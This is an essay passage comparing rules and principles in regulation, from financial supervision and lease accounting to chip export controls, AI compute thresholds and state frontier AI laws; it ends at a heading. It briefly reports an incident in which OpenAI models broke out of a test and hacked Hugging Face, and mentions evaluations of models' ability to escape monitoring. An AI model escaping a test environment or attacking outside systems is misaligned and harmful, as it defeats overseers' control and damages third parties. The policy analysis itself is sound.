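The FSA's case against Citigroup is the best example of what principles could do. Five traders in Citigroup's London office wrote a program to place sell orders for European government bonds on many markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and then bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices, disrupting several markets for days. No rule forbade this, because nobody had imagined it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took £9.96 million of profit, solely for breaches of the principles on due care and proper risk management. A regulator with only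 detailed rules could only have written a new rule for future cases.

### Four forms and seven paradoxes

We can't tell much about how officials use principles from seeing them in a rulebook, so Black distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation. In the formal version, broad principles appear in the rulebook. In the substantive version, officials discuss with firms what a requirement is for, look at results, examine firms' own management systems, and raise penalties gradually when persuasion fails. The full version combines the two. In the polycentric version, trade associations, consultants and others also help decide what the principles mean.

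A regulator can practice principles-based supervision without a principles-based law in force. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 but never brought it into force, and its securities commission changed how it supervised firms anyway. A state that merely writes "safe and secure" into a statute has the principles but not the supervision, and the plan for frontier AI requires both.

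Even the full version has problems, which Black sets out as seven paradoxes.

| Paradox | What principles offer | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Room for judgement | Officials adopt precise readings that firms may not know about |
| Communication | A plain statement of purpose | Guidance piles up, and lawyers read it differently from officials |
| Compliance | Freedom to choose a method | Firms play safe, and consultants sell them similar systems |
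| Enforcement | Flexibility, provided that penalties make the principles credible | Harsh penalties make firms demand detailed rules |
| Internal management | A bigger role for compliance staff | Weak compliance departments cannot cope |
| Ethics | A reason to ask what is right | Firms ask what they can get away with |
| Trust | A way to build trust | Nothing works unless some trust already exists |

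London's junior stock market illustrates the paradox of interpretation. Its rules set no minimum for the share of a company that the public must be able to buy, but the exchange expected at least 10%. Advisers who dealt with the exchange every week knew this, but an outsider would not have learned it from reading the rules.

The paradox of ethics is more worrying for frontier AI. A firm that is unsure what a principle requires has to treat a wrong guess as a business risk. Consultants then advise it to compare the cost of complying with the likely cost of a penalty, and breaking the principle becomes an option. A regulator can order a bank that sold unsuitable insurance to pay compensation, but no penalty would undo the damage if a developer's model helped someone make a weapon.

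Black adds that detailed rules have most of the same problems. Firms still calculate the odds under a thousand-page rulebook, and the rulebook doesn't strengthen a weak compliance department.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, suffered a run in September 2007, and the wider financial crisis soon made "principles-based" regulation sound like an excuse for doing nothing. In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2010) examines what actually failed.

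The FSA planned to monitor Northern Rock closely and continuously. In practice, its supervisors were remote and contacted the bank only occasionally, so senior officials greatly overestimated the attention it was getting. More generally, supervisors of large banks checked that the right committees and procedures existed, and left business strategy to management. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, later told Parliament that politicians had pressed it to be less intrusive, partly out of fear that London would lose business.

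None of this followed from the wording of the eleven Principles. The FSA kept them after the crisis and changed its supervision instead. It increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began to question banks' business models as well as their procedures. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts at financial firms and turned down 25. It also raised its fines and began to punish senior individuals.

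The FSA had already been much tougher on firms that sold to ordinary customers. From 2006 it ran a programme called Treating Customers Fairly, based on a single principle. Firms had to show they were fair at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints, and send mystery shoppers to check their own sales staff. The share of enforcement cases that relied on principles alone rose from 30% to 44% in a year. Black concludes that the FSA's problem was arguably that it had not been principles-based enough, since it never supervised the big banks this way.

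That defence is persuasive about Northern Rock, but it could excuse almost any failure, because a critic can always say afterwards that the supervisors should have tried harder. Principles also make supervision harder, because deciding whether a bank is taking "due care" takes more skill and political support than checking a number. Even with close supervision under Treating Customers Fairly, it was still too early in 2008 to tell whether the programme had reduced mis-selling.

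Detailed rules did not clearly do better in the crisis. It hit countries with many kinds of regulation, and according to Black, every technique failed at least once. The FSA had also turned to principles partly because detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that principles need supervision, but weak evidence that rules should replace them.

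### The Consumer Duty

Britain has since returned to broad standards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over regulating firms' conduct in 2013, introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including products that suit their needs, fair value, information they can understand and proper support.

Three years later, there is more evidence about firms' paperwork than about their customers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026) reports that the regulator found more board involvement and more use of data in firms' second annual reports to their boards, but that the quality of the firms' analysis varied.

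In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how 56 firms monitored outcomes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty*. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* reports that some firms had never clearly defined a good or a poor outcome, and some measured things like sales rates that had little to do with how customers fared. CMS's *FCA Review* adds that firms often could not show whether a change to a product had helped anyone. Some relied too much on complaints, although customers who don't understand a product may not know they have reason to complain.

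These findings don't show that the duty has failed, since a firm can treat its customers well but do a poor job of measuring it. Linklaters' *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration* had noted after an early review of retail banks that many of the FCA's criticisms concerned evidence, not conduct. A firm that receives such criticism may spend money on improving its records instead of its conduct. Frontier developers could respond to a broad safety duty in the same way, by writing longer safety cases without changing their models.

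Firms have also asked for more clarity. Nazir reports in *FCA to consult on Consumer Duty scope and exemptions* that, after hearing from them, the FCA promised in September 2025 to clarify where the duty applies. It planned to consult on chains of firms that sell one another's products and on customers outside Britain. Both are questions about whom the duty covers, and a regulator can answer them with a rule while leaving "good outcomes" as a standard.

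Meanwhile, the FCA has been cutting older requirements now that the Consumer Duty is in force. Its *Consumer Duty requirements review*, updated in June 2026, describes this work to streamline rules and reduce complexity. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to become more rule-based as regulators learn, but British financial regulation has become more rule-based in some ways and less so in others.

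Guidance has accumulated too. In March 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in explaining products to customers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026) notes that the examples were not meant to create new requirements, but that firms should use them to judge whether they need to improve. A cautious compliance officer will probably treat them as requirements anyway, which is how Braithwaite's non-binding detail can become binding in practice.

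### Rules for the regulator

Black gives a political reason why the FSA could be strict with firms that sold to the public and gentle with large investment banks. The firms that sold to the public had customers who voted, and they could not easily move abroad. The investment banks could leave, and London was competing with New York for their business. Frontier developers look more like the investment banks. Governments want them to stay and fear falling behind other countries, so close oversight is the part of the plan most likely to weaken under pressure.

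Frontier AI is easier to supervise than finance in one respect. The FSA had thousands of firms to watch, while a frontier regulator might have five. That regulator could keep a team in each company, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, if it could recruit people who understood the work.

A legislature could protect that oversight by writing principles for the developers and precise rules for the regulator. For example, it could require the regulator to inspect each developer at least four times a year, publish its findings, and explain to the legislature every year which principles it was ready to turn into rules. An inspection rule would have exposed the neglect of Northern Rock long before the run. Officials could still meet the quota with four superficial visits, but publishing the findings would make that harder to hide.

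The yearly explanation deals with another risk, which is that the later rules never arrive or only copy what companies already do. If developers write the first frameworks, their habits may become "best practice" and then law. The regulator would need evidence from outside testers to show that a common practice was too weak.

The agent platform could also start with the open wording, study the complaints for a few months, and then set the $100 figure. But it has good reason to write its rule early, because it cannot assign a supervisor to each of 50,000 agents and will learn about ordinary shopping far faster than a government will learn about dangerous models.

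## Do precise thresholds hold? Accounting, chips and AI training

The $100 line is invented, but accountants, chip designers and AI developers have worked under real numerical limits, some of them for decades. Their behavior near those limits is the best available test of the claim that a precise line leads people to stop just short of it.

### Leases at 89.6%

A company that needs a machine for most of the machine's working life can lease it or borrow money to buy it. Either way, the company has the machine and owes years of payments. Until the end of 2018, though, an American company could report the two deals differently. If the lease counted as a capital lease, the company recorded an asset and a debt, much as if it had bought the machine with a loan. If it counted as an operating lease, the company treated the payments as rent and mentioned future ones only in the notes to its accounts.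 A company that wanted to look less indebted therefore preferred operating leases.

A lease was a capital lease if it met any one of four tests. Two were that the company ended up owning the asset, or that it had the right to buy the asset at a bargain price. The other two were numerical thresholds, met if the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's expected life or if the present value of the minimum payments was at least 90% of the asset's value.

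Suppose a company leases a $1 million machine for seven of the ten years it will last, paying at the end of each year. At 8% interest, seven payments of $172,000 have a present value of about $895,500, or 89.6% of the machine's value, so the company reports no debt. If each payment is $173,000 instead, the present value is about $900,700, and the company has to report roughly that much debt.

Companies could stay under the line without changing much about the deal. They could sign a shorter lease with an option to renew, or make part of the rent depend on sales, since that part did not count as a minimum payment. They could also pay an insurer to guarantee the machine's value at the end of the lease, because an outsider's guarantee, unlike the company's own, did not count towards the 90%. In 2005 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, estimated that public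 companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future operating lease payments that did not appear on their balance sheets. Much of that was ordinary rent for shops and offices, so the figure doesn't measure avoidance.

### What auditors saw and what finance chiefs did

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) examines how companies behave under precise and vague wording. It uses a questionnaire given to 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. They described 515 attempts by clients to manage earnings, meaning to steer reported profit towards a figure they wanted.

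When an accounting standard was precise, managers tended to restructure transactions to fit it. When it was imprecise, they tended to leave transactions alone and presumably argued for a convenient reading of the standard. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in these cases than when managers misapplied a precise standard or restructured a transaction around an imprecise one. Overall, auditors demanded corrections in 44% of the attempts.

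Precise standards did invite restructuring, as their critics expect, but managers tried to get around vague standards too, using a different method that also tended to work. Auditors were also more likely to insist on a correction when the client was small, which gives some reason to doubt that a regulator would hold the largest AI companies to an open standard.

The survey is limited because the auditors all came from one firm, relied on memory, and could describe only the attempts they had noticed. They might not have recognized a well-designed lease as an attempt.

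Experiments avoid the last problem. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis ran two with chief financial officers, reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011). Some participants applied a more precise standard and others a less precise one, and the company's audit committee (the directors who oversee its accounts) was either strong or weak. Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) describes the participants as nearly 100 American financial reporting executives who considered hypothetical leases. Reporting aggressively meant keeping a lease off the balance sheet when its substance suggested it belonged there.

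Executives with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively. They also agreed with one another more, as the Australian nursing-home inspectors had done. A strong audit committee restrained executives who applied the precise standard but made no difference to the others. Brattle, a consulting firm, suggests that fear of litigation may explain why the less precise standard led to more cautious reporting. If so, executives were cautious because they expected somebody to challenge their judgement later.

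*Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation* reports a similar result from an experiment with 96 accounting students. Students with a motive to report aggressively did so more often under rules than under principles.

Studies of real accounts disagree with each other. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) used data from 2007 to 2009 to compare large companies under American standards with matched companies under international ones, which had no 75% or 90% test. The pattern agreed with the experiments. But *The standard-setters' toolkit* found that neither omitting the bright lines nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the number of leases they treated as capital leases. It covers retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United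 States, including the period when Australia and Britain moved to international standards.

The second finding deserves considerable weight because it covers real companies in countries that changed their rules. Accountants who had used 90% for years may have kept using it as a rule of thumb after it was removed from the text. If so, guidance hardened into a rule, as Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw in American nursing homes, and removing a number from the text is not enough to stop people using it.

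### Taking away the reward

The international standard, which gave companies indicators instead of percentages, also had problems. Wynder, Baxter and Laing (2012) note that many of these indicators were meant to catch leases that companies had structured to keep off the balance sheet. In July 2006 the international and American standard-setters made leases a joint priority. They later planned to finish in 2011 but took until early 2016, and most large companies applied the new standards from 2019.

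Under the new standards, companies put nearly all leases of more than a year on the balance sheet. American companies still sort leases into two kinds, and under the official guidance the old thresholds of 75% and 90% are still a reasonable way to do it. The thresholds now mainly affect how the cost appears in the income statement. Because the debt appears on the balance sheet either way, a company has much less reason to care whether its lease comes to 89% or 91%. The standard-setters removed most of the reward for staying below the threshold, an option that people debating rules and standards tend to overlook.

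The lease results apply more to the agent platform than to frontier developers. A company could move a lease from 90.1% to 89.6% by changing the paperwork, and an agent developer can split a payment almost as easily. A frontier developer that trains a model on less computing power to stay under a threshold normally gets a weaker model, a drawback the lessee did not face.

The case for open standards is also somewhat weaker for AI. The executives in the experiments came from a trained profession and had reason to worry about lawsuits. AI safety testing has no comparable body of shared practice, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, use a mathematical model to show that principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce, so low penalties weaken the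 case for principles.

### Nvidia and the export limits

American export controls on AI chips are an unusually clear test of precise thresholds, because the government publishes its limits and Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, publishes its chips' specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992.

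On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to sell China any chip that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. A month later Nvidia confirmed that it was making the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The company said the new chip met the government's "clear test". Nvidia had probably begun work on it before the rule came out, since BIS had written to the company about the A100 in August.

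In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but kept the slower link. Link speed matters when thousands of chips train a model together, so this was a handicap, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also set lower score limits for chips with high performance per square millimetre, to stop companies from combining many smaller chips. Within about three weeks, news reports described Nvidia's next design for China, the H20. It scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed at least advance notice to the government.

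| Date | What BIS controlled | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips scoring 4,800 or more with links of 600 GB/s or more | A800 after a month and H800 after five, both with 400 GB/s links |
| October 2023 | Chips scoring 4,800 or more at any link speed, with lower limits for denser chips | Reports of the H20, scoring 2,368, within about three weeks |
| April 2025 | By letter, the H20 and chips matching its memory or link speed | Reports of a Chinese version with slower memory within seven weeks |
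| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing, instead of near-certain refusal, for chips scoring under 21,000 with memory slower than 6,500 GB/s | Nvidia's H200, scoring about 15,800, became eligible |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that give companies from China and certain other countries a total of more than 12,000,000 | Too early to tell |

Nvidia needed weeks or a few months for each redesign, while BIS took 11 months to respond to the A800 and 17 to the H20. Those months were valuable to Nvidia, whose sales in China came to about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. The earlier estimate of patching costs included the harm done while a gap stays open, which here was probably far larger than the cost of drafting.

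It is less clear whether all of this was creative compliance. The test in *Good Faith and Law Evasion* is whether the new conduct offends the law's purpose as much as the old conduct did. The H800 comes close to meeting that test, since it kept the arithmetic speed that made the H100 useful for training. The H20 has only about 15% of that speed, so the 2023 limits forced Nvidia to give up most of what BIS was trying to control. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at running trained models. BIS had chosen a measure that tracked training, and running models then became much more important. Nvidia found the gap, but even a designer with no interest in selling to China might have built a chip that the measure described badly.

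### The letter as a backstop

When the 2023 chip export limits came out, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, expected to update them at least once a year. That December she warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular threshold to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

BIS can act almost that fast. It can tell a company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, without first amending the published rule. It sent such letters for the A100 and H100 in August 2022, weeks before the first rule, and for the H20 in April 2025. The H20 letter came 16 months after Raimondo's warning, so the delay came from deciding to act and had little to do with drafting.

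The letters serve partly as an anti-avoidance clause, since officials can restrict a chip based on what it can be used for, even if it passes the test. They are fairer than such a clause in one way, because they apply only to future sales and nobody is penalized for having relied on the published number. But this also makes them a weaker deterrent, since a company keeps what it has already earned, as Nvidia did with its H20 sales before April 2025.

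These letters also bind only the companies that receive them, and the public may never see them. Nvidia disclosed the April letter to investors because losing the sales would hurt its results. That letter set a new threshold, because it covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. By late May, Reuters was reporting that Nvidia planned a chip with slower memory.

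This decision was easy to make and also easy to reverse. In July 2025, three months after the letter, Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The January 2026 rule went further and opened the way for much faster chips. The government has lowered the limits to close gaps and raised them to suit trade policy, and a reader of the published rules could not have predicted either change very well.

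### Renting instead of buying

The October 2022 export controls applied to physical chips, so a Chinese company did not need a licence to rent chips in another country. A data centre in Southeast Asia could buy the chips and sell the company computing time over the internet. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have restricted such data centres, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

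BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, which it said was meant to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, just over four years after the first controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 units of performance to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is the performance of about 760 H100 chips.

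BIS clearly had earlier workarounds in mind. The total includes "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading its chips over several buildings. The control still applies if the operator later changes customers or if somebody builds the chips into a foreign product. BIS added licence requirements for five countries where it saw a risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

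The number is a rule, but "linked" is closer to a standard, because somebody has to judge whether two sites work as one. Morrison Foerster, writing on the day the rule took effect, advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese and other affected customers from the rest. Separating it could be ordinary compliance, since it keeps other customers out of the count, but it would also start any dispute over whether the sites are still linked. The firm identified the threshold and the method of adding sites together as issues for the industry to raise in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

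The limit is tight enough to matter. A customer running 760 H100s at 40% of their top speed would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

### Ten to the 25th and ten to the 26th

Training-compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as a developer of such a model whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

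Developers can estimate the number of operations fairly easily. For each token, or fragment of text, that a model reads, training takes about six operations per parameter in use. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although the model competed with some of the best in the world when it came out.

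Both laws address the most obvious form of splitting. California adds the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. The European Commission's guidelines also count computing used to make artificial training data. The guidelines let developers report an estimate they judge accurate to within 30%, so a model reported just below 10^25 could be just above it.

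There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately kept a model's training below either threshold. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because laboratories usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot look for a cluster of models just below 10^26, as they could for payments just below $100 in a platform's logs.

### A line that fails without any gaming

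In December 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which charts how well successive Claude models predict text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the post also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set capability records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms.

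This could have happened without anyone trying to get around SB 53. A company that learns to train the same model with less computing power saves money, so it would want to do so even without the law. The threshold stopped measuring what the legislature had cared about, much as the H20's score became less relevant when running models came to matter more. SB 53 was barely a year old, which fits Schuett and colleagues' warning that specific rules can quickly become outdated.

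The disclosure covers most models but not all. The LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the largest Claude models could still have crossed the threshold. If one did, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, with all the duties that apply to the company. But some duties depend on the model involved. LexBlog notes that a developer need not report a critical safety incident if the model involved does not itself qualify as a frontier model.

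Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, went further, saying that relying on the compute threshold alone had left a July 2026 incident outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, instead blame the narrow definition of a reportable incident. Under either explanation, the gap was in the wording of the rules.

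Algorithms improve quickly enough to age any fixed number. An estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year's time. It would slip below 10^25 after t years, where

6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3

If California lowered its threshold to the European level, it would gain about 15 months before models with today's abilities fell below it again. The estimate is rough, and a slower rate would give the state more time, but the legislature would still have to keep revisiting the threshold.

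### Up or down?

Anthropic nevertheless recommends lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. IT之家 reports that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has argued for the lower figure since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

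Other researchers worry about the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold will cover more models every year as companies build larger clusters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

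Both concerns are reasonable. A threshold of 10^25 can cover a weak model from a company that bought a lot of chips and miss a more capable one from a company with better methods. Over time, the threshold becomes both more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive, and moving it in either direction makes one of these errors worse.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objects to the lower figure on behalf of start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic that used 10^25, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kumar and Manning's forecast gives this some support, although a few hundred models would involve far fewer companies than most of Silicon Valley. A revenue test like California's would protect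 most small companies, but it would also exempt one that trained a dangerous model, which becomes easier as training gets cheaper.

Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the number of new models it caught each year would stay fairly steady, at around 15. But efficient developers would find it even easier to stay below the threshold, because it would rise with each record training run while they needed less computing than before. A regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may well be keeping secret.

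How much a misplaced threshold matters depends on what happens above it, as it did with leases. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve notification and a closer look, and should update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes. If crossing the threshold only means filing a notice and going through some tests, catching a harmless model is little more than a nuisance for its developer, while missing a dangerous one could be far more serious. That is a good argument for a low threshold with light requirements, and for basing heavier duties on something other than compute.

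### Reaching models below the line

The EU also lets the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how widely people use it. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

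Conversely, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. A developer can also ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but not until six months after it was made.

This power covers a case that an anti-avoidance clause would miss. The platform's clause could not help the user whose shop billed each lamp separately for its own reasons, because nobody was trying to avoid the rule. The Commission doesn't have to show that a developer kept its training run small on purpose, so it can designate a model that stayed under 10^25 simply through good engineering. But it has to find out about the model first. Developers above the line must notify the Commission within two weeks, while those below it have no such duty, so the Commission relies heavily on the scientists to watch the right companies.

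The Commission can change the EU's figure itself through secondary legislation, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. When it does, it has to consider how complex it would be to decide who is covered and whether outsiders could verify the answer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Both criteria favour another numerical threshold.

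Many companies start from somebody else's model and train it further. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, the threshold is 10^25. When the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

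The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it can depart from the test in unusual cases. It may need to, because later training can add a lot of ability. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's figures that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because the company had improved the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. An outside company might achieve a similar gain with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

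Pretraining loss could replace compute as the basis for limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Nvidia responded in a similar way when BIS limited chips' link speed but not their arithmetic performance.

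Anthropic would instead rely on independent evaluators inside the laboratories and on tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI is already doing. These measures are much closer to what legislators fear than a count of operations. But they take longer to apply and leave more room for argument, and a developer can influence the results by testing its own model half-heartedly. A compute threshold would still help a regulator choose which models to test, because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to evaluate.

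## Who decides what an open safety duty means?

A test can show that a model is good at hacking, but somebody still has to decide what level of skill is too dangerous. A law that tells developers to keep risks "acceptable" leaves that decision to whoever applies it, which is the main worry about open standards. Three American states have mostly left the decision to the companies. The European Union had independent experts draw up a code with the companies and their critics, and US federal officials have been deciding one model at a time.

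Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* suggests testing any such arrangement by asking whether a regulator can judge a company's compliance against something other than the company's own choices. If not, the company is writing the standard that the regulator will apply to it.

### Companies that write their own duty

Suppose the agent platform replaced its payment rule with a requirement that each developer publish and follow its own payment policy. One developer promises to ask users before "unusually large" purchases. When the user complains about the lamps, a reviewer can only ask whether $180 is unusually large, and the developer who wrote the phrase will be ready to argue that it isn't.

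California's SB 53 works in much this way. A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings, its required contents include independent assessments, internal governance, incident response plans, and protection for unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

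The law names these topics but lets the company decide how to address them. According to a California Assembly (2025) analysis of the July 2025 version, the bill prescribed no particular standards for companies' plans. In the final version, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer "approaches" incorporating technical standards, according to the digest of California Legislature's *SB 53*. A company that adopts very few of them could comply by describing that approach accurately.

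Still, a framework under SB 53 binds a company more than a voluntary promise does, because a company that broke its own safety policy used to risk mainly bad publicity and now also risks a fine. ZwillGen points out that large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with their frameworks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can still weaken a promise in its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

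The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. One developer might promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on a particular hacking test until outside specialists have approved its safeguards. A rival might promise only "appropriate safeguards" for models with strong hacking skills. If both release a model that scores 61% without consulting anyone, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. Both face the same maximum fine, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the rival's wording. The few customers, employees and journalists who read and compare the two documents may push companies to be more specific.

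### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have decided what "unreasonable" meant. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments, which dropped that ban. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendments became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California. The two laws now have largely identical scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

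Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| State | Framework duty begins | Outside check on the company | Maximum penalty |
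|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Annual independent audit | $3 million per violation |

The auditor in Illinois can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor's report must address whether the developer "substantially complied". That phrase is itself an open standard, so the law leaves part of the interpretation to the auditor.

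Auditing is a real improvement on self-assessment, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In the survey by Nelson and colleagues, accounting auditors were less likely to insist on corrections when the client was large, and every client under this law will be large. An auditor who checks whether a company kept its promises also doesn't have to judge whether the promises were good.

Companies influenced the content of state AI safety laws before they began to interpret them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws with the EU's and with companies' voluntary policies, finds that the most pro-regulatory bills failed and that the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. Illinois also adjusted its bill to meet objections, including some from Anthropic, according to the Daily Herald.

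### The record so far

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a more detailed case. Governments that act early may lock in a bad policy, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which officials can then check and use to write better laws. Schuett and colleagues recommended much the same sequence.

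A year after the law passed, California's ability to check developers is still less developed than its trust in them. Ziosi and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be, and until it does, a vague one will be hard to enforce. Few people can do this work. Since working on the report, one author has joined the California office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

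Critics wanted more from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient", partly because several companies had already said that their models posed greater biological risks. *Trust but Verify* does not really disagree, since it calls SB 53 a first step, but the two papers differ over how long that step should last.

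### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

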